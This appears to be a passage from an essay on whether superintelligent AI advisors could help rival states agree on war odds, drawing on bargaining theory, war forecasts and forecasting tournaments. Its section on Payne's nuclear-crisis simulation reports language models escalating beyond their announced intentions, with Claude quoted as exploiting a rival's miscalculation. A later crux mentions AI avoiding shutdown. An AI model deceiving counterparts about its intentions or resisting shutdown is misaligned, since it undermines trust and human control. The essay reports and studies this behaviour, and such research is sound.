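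Fearon argues that AI won't make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House). Nobody could test a disarming strike in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. These obstacles might help two advisors agree that the strike was too risky, even if they disagreed about its exact chance of success. Karl Mueller adds in another chapter that leaders might still start a preventive war because they wrongly believed a rival was close to such a capability. Honest advisors could be very useful in correcting that belief.

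Sarah Kreps makes a more hopeful argument in the same collection. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence, when states can't tell what their rivals have. Afterwards, governments and companies could run separate simulations with common rules for stress tests, input assumptions and the format of results. Even partly matching forecasts would give diplomats a shared starting point. Kreps acknowledges that these systems might compound flawed assumptions. Common rules would at least show which assumptions caused a disagreement, though they couldn't supply evidence about a weapon nobody had used.

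AI would also change how much the two sides could disagree and still reach a deal. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024), a response paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, considers its effects on each part of the bargaining model. If machines replaced soldiers, both sides might lose less by fighting, and the bargaining range would shrink. If each side's expected loss fell from 10% of the prize to 3%, a deal would be possible only if the advisors' estimates differed by at most 6 points, instead of 20. The 10-point gap over the wonder-weapon would then be enough to prevent a deal. But AI could also make forces more destructive, which would widen the range, and Lindsay notes that drones in Ukraine have made the war of attrition worse.

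The prize itself may become more valuable. Lindsay points out that Taiwan's chip factories could make the island more important to the United States. If the prize doubled in value and the expected losses stayed the same, the permitted gap would halve, because the losses would be half as large relative to the prize.

Lindsay also expects fighting between automated forces to be highly chaotic. That would make the winner harder to predict, but it wouldn't necessarily make the advisors disagree. Two meteorologists with the same model can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but both will put the chance of rain near the seasonal average. The advisors would find it harder to agree on the odds if they disagreed about how the fighting works, as they might if two kinds of drone swarm had never fought each other.

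### Which wars the advisors could forecast alike

The advisors are most likely to agree on a forecast when one side is clearly stronger and both sides use familiar weapons. They can then check their models against past conflicts, and small differences between the models hardly affect the result. They could also agree on the odds in an evenly matched campaign that depended mostly on luck or randomised plans, provided they agreed on what each combination of plans would lead to.

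Long, closely fought wars are harder to forecast because a small disagreement about the quality of each side's forces can lead to a large disagreement about who would win. The first major war between AI-run forces would probably be harder still, since neither advisor would have a record of similar wars with which to correct its model. Even a good model of the weapons might not be enough, because a government can misjudge how long its enemy will be willing to fight.

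## Agreeing about power without agreeing about resolve

Suppose the two advisors agree about how every battle would probably go. Their governments could still go to war, as in Gartzke's example, if one government misjudged how much loss the other would accept to get what it wants.

### Where power and resolve enter the bargaining model

Material power is the forces, technology, industry and plans that determine a side's chance of winning if both sides fight. Resolve is how much loss a side will accept for what is at stake. In the bargaining model, power sets the chance of winning, and resolve sets how heavily a side weighs its losses against the prize.

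A side can be resolute because it minds losses less or because it values the prize more, and both have the same effect in the model. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay note that theorists therefore often use uncertainty about costs to represent uncertainty about resolve.

Morale is harder to classify as power or resolve. Slantchev and Tarar count the morale of the armed forces among the things that determine a side's chance of winning. That makes sense, because an army whose troops run away will probably lose however much its government wants to win. A government's willingness to accept casualties is part of its resolve, but heavy losses can demoralize the troops and turn the government against the war at the same time. Nuclear weapons are also hard to classify, because the warheads are part of a side's power, while its willingness to risk retaliation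 by using them is part of its resolve.

The distinction between power and resolve matters most in wars that end when one side gives up. Suppose B would win 30% of the time if both sides fought to the end. B can't win in the first year, but it has an 80% chance of surviving it. A's leaders intend to fight to the end, so A's advisor puts B's chance of winning at 30%. B's advisor thinks there is a 50% chance that A will give up after a year if B is still fighting, so it puts B's chance at 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The advisors agree about every battle, but their forecasts of B's chance of winning the prize differ by 25 points. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, their combined loss of 20% would be smaller than that gap, and the two sides couldn't reach a deal.

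Two advisors comparing forecasts should therefore give two separate estimates: each side's odds of winning if both fight to the end, and the chance that each side would give up first. In most of the examples below, both sides would fight to the end, so resolve affects only the terms they would accept before the war.

### War with agreed odds

Suppose both advisors give B a 60% chance of winning, and this is common knowledge. War would cost A 10% of the prize. It would cost B 5% if B is resolute and 35% if B is reluctant. B knows which it is, but A considers the two equally likely. A resolute B will accept any offer of at least 55% of the prize, and a reluctant B any offer of at least 25%. A makes a single offer, as in the earlier model where it was unsure of B's strength.

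If A offers 55%, B accepts whether it is resolute or not, and A keeps 45%. If A offers 25%, a reluctant B accepts and A keeps 75%, but a resolute B fights, and fighting is worth 40% − 10% = 30% to A. A averages 52.5% with the low offer, so it makes that offer, and they go to war half the time.

When B is resolute, any division that gives it between 55% and 70% is better for both sides than war. The advisors' agreement about the odds guarantees that this bargaining range exists, but A still doesn't know where its lower end is. A would make the generous offer only if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to be resolute.

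The private information in Fearon's first explanation of war is about "capabilities and resolve", and the convergence argument addresses only capabilities. Slantchev and Tarar point out that in Fearon's own version of the offer model, the uncertainty is about costs rather than strength.

### Why news about strength differs from news about costs

If A learns that B is stronger than it thought, A expects less from war. In the earlier example where B had either a 40% or a 70% chance of winning, war was worth 35% of the prize to A on average. If A had learned that B was strong, that value would have fallen to 20%. In the agreed-odds example, war is worth 30% of the prize to A whether B is resolute or reluctant, so learning B's cost of war tells A only what B will accept.

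When A was unsure of B's strength, a weak B could gain by making the demand a strong B would make, because A's prospects in war depended on which type of B it faced. Agreement about power makes this bluff impossible. Suppose B makes the single demand instead of A. B can ask for just under 70% of the prize, and A will accept because it would get only 30% by fighting. A doesn't need to know B's cost of fighting to decide this, so there is no war.

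So changing who makes the offer would prevent the war in the agreed-odds example. But A would then get only about 30% of the prize instead of the 52.5% it expects from gambling on a low offer, so it has no reason to agree to the change.

### What any bargaining procedure could achieve

Fey and Ramsay ask whether better procedures could solve these problems. They analyse every possible procedure, including counteroffers, threats, mediation and arbitration, rather than a single sequence of offers. They require only that agreements be voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement that is worse for it than war.

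They can do this because of a result from economics called the revelation principle. Suppose each side tells a neutral device its private information, and the device plays that side's part in the negotiation exactly as the side would have. Neither side can gain by lying, because the device makes the best use of the information for that side. So for any procedure, there is another with the same outcome in which both sides report honestly. If no procedure with honest reporting can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

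When both sides know the odds and only their costs are private, an arbitrator can always prevent war by offering each side a share equal to its chance of winning. In the agreed-odds example, B gets 60% and A gets 40%, which is better for both than war, whatever B's cost is. The LessWrong writer expected rational agents to choose this same division.

A procedure that always keeps the peace can't give a resolute B more than a reluctant one, though a resolute B may feel it deserves more. Fey and Ramsay prove that if costs can be as low as zero, every such procedure must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning. If resolute countries got better terms, reluctant ones would act resolute to get them too, and without a risk of war, nothing would deter them. So resolve can bring a country better terms only if the procedure sometimes ends in war. In every procedure, a more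 resolute country runs at least as high a risk of war as a less resolute one.

When strength is private, there may be no procedure that guarantees peace. The strongest type of B insists on a large share of the prize, and weaker types can imitate it, so A has to give every type that share on average. A will do this only if what it keeps is at least as much as it expects to get from fighting a B of unknown strength. In the table, war costs A 10% of the prize, all of B's types are equally likely, and B's cost is also 10% unless the row lists a different figure.

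| What A doesn't know | Share that satisfies every type of B | Most A will give an unknown B | Can some procedure guarantee peace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B's cost is 5% or 35% (B wins 60% of the time) | 55% | 70% | Yes |
| Whether B wins 40% or 70% of the time | 60% | 65% | Yes |
| Whether B wins 25%, 50% or 75% of the time | 65% | 60% | No |

In the last row, an outside power could make peace possible by adding 5% of the prize's value to the settlement. Fey and Ramsay warn that when the costs of war are low, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

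Their historical examples show the same contrast. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office knew Germany's armaments fairly well but was unsure how far Hitler would go to gain territory. Before the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but didn't know how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

This partly supports the convergence argument. If the advisors made the odds common knowledge, they would remove the kind of uncertainty that can make every procedure fail, and leave a kind that a simple rule could handle. But the two governments would still have to adopt the rule. In the agreed-odds example, A gets 40% from the arbitrator and expects 52.5% from its gamble, so it would rather gamble. It might accept the rule as part of a treaty covering many future disputes, since it would be the side with the hidden costs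 in some of them.

### When both power and resolve are uncertain

Fey and Ramsay left to later work the case where both kinds of uncertainty are present. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) models it with two rounds of bargaining between a strong country and a weak one, neither of which knows the other's exact capabilities or resolve. The strong country makes an offer, and if the weak one refuses, they fight. The fighting may decide the war, or both sides may survive to bargain again.

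Under some conditions, both sides can then rationally expect the war to go their way. The strong country makes a harsh offer because it hopes that its enemy is too weak to survive the first battle, which would spare it from ever making concessions. The weak country refuses because it hopes to survive and then find that the strong country lacks the resolve to continue. If the strong country does lack resolve, it makes a more generous offer in the second round. Debs argues that this logic captures important features of the Pacific War of 1941–1945.

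The model qualifies Blainey's view that a clear advantage for one side prevents war, because the two sides can still disagree about whether the stronger one will keep fighting. If the advisors agreed about the weak country's forces, the strong country could no longer wrongly hope that the weak country would collapse, but the weak country could still hope that its enemy would tire of the war.

### Whether a superhuman analyst could read resolve

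Resolve is harder to observe than tanks, which a satellite can photograph, because it depends on what leaders are thinking. It can also change quickly if a government falls or an attack makes people more determined to resist. Leaders may not know how much they would tolerate until the losses begin.

Leaders' uncertainty about their own resolve isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose that in the agreed-odds example, B's leaders are as unsure as A whether war would cost them 5% or 35%. Their expected cost is 20%, so they will accept any offer of at least 60% − 20% = 40%. A can work this out, so it offers 40% and there is no war. The war in the original example happened because B knew its own cost of war and A didn't.

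A superhuman analyst could create a new problem. Suppose A's advisor studies B's leaders and correctly concludes that they would suffer a 35% loss. A might then offer 25%, and B's leaders would refuse because they still believed a fight was worth 40% to them. A's advisor would have to know what B's leaders believed about themselves as well as how they would really react. B's advisor could help by telling them the truth, but they might find it harder to accept a forecast about their own nerve than one about missiles.

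Conduct does provide evidence of resolve. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argues in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) that resolve depends on both the person and the situation. Drawing on experiments and a study of great powers' military interventions between 1946 and 2003, Kertzer finds that patience, attitudes to risk, concern for honour and self-control help explain how people weigh the costs of fighting against those of backing down. An advisor could look for these traits in a leader's decisions over decades, but it would have to measure them before the war, because judging resolve only by who held out longest is useless for prediction.

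Demands can also be informative, even when a state gives up nothing by making them. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that a larger demand makes a state seem more resolute if the bargaining lets both sides share the benefits of avoiding war, but not if it consists of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* considers disputes over more than one issue. If a state cares much more about an island than about fishing rights, for example, it has a reason to say so, because its rival might then concede the island and keep the fishing rights.

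A's advisor wouldn't have to read B perfectly. Suppose it can identify a resolute B and a reluctant B with equal accuracy. The risk of war in the agreed-odds example then depends on that accuracy as follows.

| Accuracy | A's offer if the advisor judges B resolute | A's offer if it judges B reluctant | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 55% | 25% | 15% |
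| 80% | 55% | 25% | 10% |
| 95% | 55% | 25% | 2.5% |

An advisor that is right 60% of the time makes no difference. Even when it judges B to be resolute, there is only a 60% chance that it's correct, and A keeps gambling unless that chance is above two thirds. The risk of war falls sharply once the advisor's accuracy is just above two thirds.

The table assumes that B doesn't try to mislead A's advisor. But a reluctant B would get 55% of the prize instead of 25% if it passed for a resolute one, so it would give up as much as 30% of the prize to do so. It could mobilize troops or dismiss ministers who favoured compromise, and its own superintelligent advisor could help it choose what to do. As with threats meant to show strength, A's advisor would learn most from actions too risky for a bluffer to copy.

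### The will to fight in Afghanistan and Ukraine

American officials misjudged two wars within a year. Many people blamed both mistakes on a failure to assess the will to fight, but the officials had also misjudged power in each case.

In July 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, President Joe Biden compared the Afghan government's 300,000 well-equipped troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters and said the Taliban were highly unlikely to take over the whole country. By the second week of August, officials citing intelligence assessments said the capital, Kabul, could fall within 90 days, but it fell less than a week later, on August 15.

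This error was partly about power. The official troop numbers included "ghost soldiers", who existed only on payrolls, and the Afghan air force depended on American contractors who were leaving. The error was also about resolve, since many units surrendered or made deals with the Taliban without much of a fight. The two were connected, because soldiers who expect no air support or supplies have less reason to die for a government they think is doomed.

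In Ukraine, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Debs notes that in February 2022 most analysts expected Russia to win quickly, capturing Kyiv as the Ukrainian army collapsed. By a widely used index, Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities. News reports that month said General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been. He called this a bad assessment.

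Berrier had inferred weak resolve from weak preparations. But analysts had also overestimated the Russian army, which struggled to supply and coordinate its columns. We can separate the two errors by asking how likely Ukraine was to give up at once and how likely Russia was to win quickly if Ukraine resisted. We invented the figures in this table to show how the errors combine.

| | Ukraine gives up at once | Russia wins quickly if Ukraine resists | Overall chance of a quick Russian victory |
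|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 40% | 80% | 88% |
| Only resolve corrected | 5% | 80% | 81% |
| Only power corrected | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| Both corrected | 5% | 30% | 34% |

With these figures, an analyst who judged Ukrainian resolve perfectly would have made nearly the same forecast, because they would still have expected the Russian army to win. The real proportions are unknown, but misjudging the will to fight was probably not the only reason the forecast failed.

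These cases suggest that superhuman analysis of armies would correct a good part of such errors. An advisor could find payrolls that didn't match the number of soldiers, or notice that an army had too few trucks to supply an advance. The cases also suggest that an advisor should estimate power and resolve separately, then consider how each affects the other, instead of assuming that a well-equipped army is willing to fight.

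### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two advisors might have to judge the resolve of governments that also relied on AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well AI models could predict each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

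On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game gave both models estimates of each side's conventional and nuclear strength, so they mostly had to guess what the rival would dare to do.

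Payne scored each option on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and the models couldn't see the scores. The table shows how far the models' predictions were from what their rivals did.

| Model making the prediction | Average error | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% |
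| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% |

The scale makes these results look better than they are. All the conventional options score between 3 and 100, so a model that predicted comprehensive sanctions would be within 50 points even if its rival launched a ground offensive. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression and Gemini overestimated it.

The models had trouble with rivals whose honesty depended on the stakes. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but when it chose an action scoring between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. According to Payne, its rivals failed to adapt, although they could see a record of its recent announcements and actions. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's shorter account of the study, quotes Claude reasoning before one such move that its rival probably expects more restraint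 and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

GPT-5.2 was hard to predict for a different reason. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost all four it played against other models, despite having more nuclear power than its opponents. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had failed to act on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won.

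Some of the other apparent failures are less clear. Just before the end of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, but a rule that randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme, to represent accidents, turned the warning into an attack, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would go, but it was right to expect a threat instead of a full attack.

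The design also encouraged aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and the instructions warned that backing down would make allies defect or lead to national destruction. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which may be due as much to the game's design as to the models. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because the scenarios varied along with them.

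*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), argues more broadly that recent work at King's College London, where Payne is a professor, offers limited insight into real escalation because the scenarios are abstract. Keay simulated more concrete conflicts, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to begin when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at risk. Keay also thinks AI is more useful for mapping the ways a crisis could develop than for predicting which one will happen.

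Payne's models were far from superintelligent, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The models also had nothing at stake, so the study provides little evidence about how well an AI could read a human leader. But it illustrates a problem that better analysis might not solve. GPT-5.2's past restraint was a good guide to its behaviour until the deadline came, and an advisor that judges resolve from conduct in ordinary times could wrongly expect restraint from a government that believes it's about to lose everything.

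### What an advisor would need to know about the rival's leaders

A's advisor would first have to work out who in B would decide between peace and war, because a president, a general staff and a ruling party may be willing to bear different losses. It would need to know how much those people value the prize and what they think they would lose in a war, including any personal losses. A leader who expects to lose office or be killed after making a concession may prefer a war that is bad for the country. The advisor would also have to estimate how all this might change under a deadline or after a first defeat, and who would take over if the leader lost power.

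B's advisor would know much of this already, since it works for B's leaders. But if B is reluctant to fight, its government has good reason to hide that from A. The schemes for conditional disclosure would be harder to use here than for military secrets. Inspectors can count tanks, but they can't check whether B's leaders have told even their own advisor the least they would accept. Letting A question a copy of B's advisor would reveal the advisor's honest opinion of its leaders, which few leaders would want their rivals to hear.

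However, A doesn't need to know exactly how much B would lose by fighting. In the agreed-odds example, A gambled because B's losses from fighting could be as low as 5% of the prize or as high as 35%. Suppose A's advisor couldn't tell which type B was, but could establish that even a reluctant B would lose only 15%. A reluctant B would then accept no less than 45%. The low offer would give A 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 30% = 42.5% on average, less than the 45% it could keep for certain, so A would make the generous offer and there would be no war. If a resolute B would lose 5% and the two types are equally likely, A makes the generous offer whenever a reluctant B would lose less than 20%.

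## Skilled human forecasters who share evidence and still disagree

Human forecasters have tried roughly the kind of exchange that the convergence argument expects from the two advisors. In 2022 and 2023, researchers brought together skilled forecasters who disagreed about the dangers facing humanity, gave them incentives to be accurate, and had them argue for weeks or months. These forecasters had no war plans to hide and nothing to gain by bluffing, so they faced fewer obstacles to agreement than the advisors of A and B would. They still disagreed widely at the end. How much this counts against the convergence argument depends on why they disagreed.

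### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within about two years. The experts studied AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general.

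Ezra Karger describes the tournament's four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
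3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final revisions.

Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The organisers paid cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar explains in a summary of the AI results. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who best predicted other people's forecasts scored highest. This is a weaker incentive to be accurate than paying people for being right, because it doesn't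 directly reward a true belief that nobody else holds.

The largest disagreement was about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In their first private forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance at 0.5% and the median AI expert at 6%. By the end, these figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups made real progress by the standard of the bargaining model, where the gap in percentage points determines whether a deal is possible.

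But Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. News during those months may have caused it, and the groups hardly converged on many other questions. Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The size of the disagreement depended heavily on the subject. The table gives each group's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

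| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Natural events, such as asteroid impacts | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups disagreed on questions where there was no long record to start from, but they gave almost identical answers about large asteroids, whose impact rate scientists can estimate from millions of years of evidence. So the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything, or worse at handling small numbers.

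Some of the arguments made no progress. Karger recalls that when an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. In Aumann's model, a well-informed person's estimate is itself evidence, even without the reasons behind it. The superforecaster gave Ord's opinion no weight, perhaps because the two forecasters had no agreed way to judge whose opinions deserved any.

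The format may also have made agreement harder. Participants who commented on the announcement complained of slow replies, hastily written notes, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. By the time the two kinds of team merged, many people had been participating for months and were tired.

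### Which group was right

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and the experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram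 in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but the scores give little reason to think they were right about AI risk. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. Fast progress is also only part of the case for extinction, since AI could advance quickly without killing everyone.

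The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so most participants would have scored better by moving towards the middle. The same is true of the two advisors in the earlier example, one of which always said 80% and the other 20%.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

One explanation for the XPT's result was that the participants hadn't engaged with each other properly. In April and May 2023, the institute tested this with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were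 all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community.

The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and holding video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even the move from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't just a misunderstanding. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement.

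If these had been two governments' estimates of A's chance of winning, and the total cost of war were 20% of the prize, narrowing the gap from 24.9 points to 19.9 would have been just enough to make a deal possible.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. For example, a concerned participant who started at 25% might think a useful crux had a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes must average 25%, because someone who expected to end up lower should already have lowered the estimate.

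One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%. The sceptics thought such a finding was only about 1% likely, and it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, but only to about 1%.

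The two sides agreed about much of the long-term future. Asked whether AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, the sceptics gave a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. They also gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

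Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining disagreement comes from broader differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

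The project later became part of a 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis*, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". Its abstract, on the Wharton School's page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, covers two studies and reports that neither side changed its long-term estimates. The abstract leaves open whether the result would hold for other experts or topics. The sample was unusual because the researchers chose people for their strong disagreement.

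Other adversarial collaborations have had more success in changing beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had worked with opponents on joint research about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run new studies to test their theories against each other, but people who disagree about the risk of human extinction can't test it by experiment.

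### Questions on which sharing information helps

Forecasters do much better together on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the XPT, helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a foreign leader losing office or a clash between two navies. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others to online teams that could share news and challenge each other's reasoning.

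*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that in the first year the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the people working alone. The most accurate forecasters joined elite teams the following year and became about 50% more accurate. The second figure is harder to interpret because these forecasters also had a new title to live up to and unusually keen teammates.

These results measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of agreement. But more accurate forecasters usually agree more closely, so sharing information probably brought many of their forecasts closer together. Forecasters also received scores as events unfolded, so a team member who kept insisting on bad forecasts would soon have had a visibly bad record.

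### Vanity or different priors

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest by the disputants' own standards, though the disputants may be deceiving themselves as well as others. People knowingly disagree all the time, although Aumann's theorem and its extensions rule this out for truth-seekers with a common prior. Different priors could explain the disagreement, but Cowen and Hanson think each person would have to assume from the start that they reason better than others. People usually object when somebody else makes that assumption.

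The XPT partly fits this account. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions that would resolve too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried other participants were, and a different prior about AI wouldn't explain that mistake by itself.

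The two sides may instead have been seeking the truth from different priors. A sceptic who reasons from how slowly the world has changed and an expert who reasons from the extinction of other mammals are using different past cases, and neither choice is obviously irrational. This fits the failure to find good cruxes, because people whose priors differ about the rest of the century may learn little about who is right from the events of the next seven years.

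The evidence doesn't clearly favour vanity or differing priors as the explanation. Both influence forecasts more when no answer is coming soon, so both predict agreement on short-range questions and disagreement on long-range ones. But Cowen and Hanson's argument became harder to avoid in 2025, when scores showed that the two groups had tied. Before then, the experts could say they knew more about AI, and the superforecasters could say they had better records. Now neither group can claim to be the better forecasters overall, though either might still have the better prior on this one question.

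### Which causes the advisors would share

A superintelligent advisor would have no reputation to protect unless its developers had trained it to care about one. It wouldn't get tired of reading notes or resent the other team, and it could handle small probabilities consistently, which people can't. When the institute first asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the typical answer was about 2%. After seeing the true odds of several rare events, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. Difficulty with small probabilities may also explain some of the disagreement in the XPT, but it would matter less in forecasting a war, where the odds are usually well away from zero.

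Selection could still produce something like loyalty to a camp. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert group probably included many people who entered the field because they were already worried. If A's generals tested several versions of their advisor and kept the one whose forecasts they found most sensible, they could end up with an advisor that sincerely shared their optimism.

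Advisors with no human weaknesses would still have different priors. One might give more weight to the record of past wars, in which the attacker's clever plan often fails, while the other gave more weight to a detailed argument that this plan would work. The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed in much the same way about how far to trust long chains of reasoning. The advisors could at least study this by checking how often the conclusions of thousands of old arguments of the same length came true.

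### Where a war forecast belongs

A forecast of who would win a war resembles the questions on which teams improve in some ways and the extinction question in others.

| | Typical geopolitical question | War between great powers | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer | Usually under a year or two | Months or years, if they fight | Decades |
| Similar past cases | Many | Few | None |
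| Feedback on earlier forecasts of the same kind | Frequent | Rare | None |

Forecasters improve by learning how their previous forecasts turned out, but great powers seldom fight each other, so forecasters get little of this feedback even when the war they are predicting is near. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning that early signs of who will turn out to be right are hard to find. Missile tests and exercises are better proxies for a war than anything the XPT had for extinction. Still, the XPT's two groups often agreed about AI in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction, which supports the earlier point that agreement about missile tests doesn't guarantee agreement about a war.

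Skilled forecasters who shared evidence would probably come close to agreement on the parts of a war that have a long record, such as supply needs, as the XPT's groups did about asteroids. A surprise attack with untried weapons is more like the XPT's question about AI, because the forecasters would first have to decide which past cases it resembles.

The advisors could get some of the missing feedback from wars between other countries. Within weeks, they could learn whether they had correctly forecast how far an offensive would advance or how many drones would get through a new kind of jamming. This record would help them forecast a long war with similar weapons, but it would be much less useful for forecasting a first strike meant to end a war within hours.

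## How closely today's AI forecasters agree, and why

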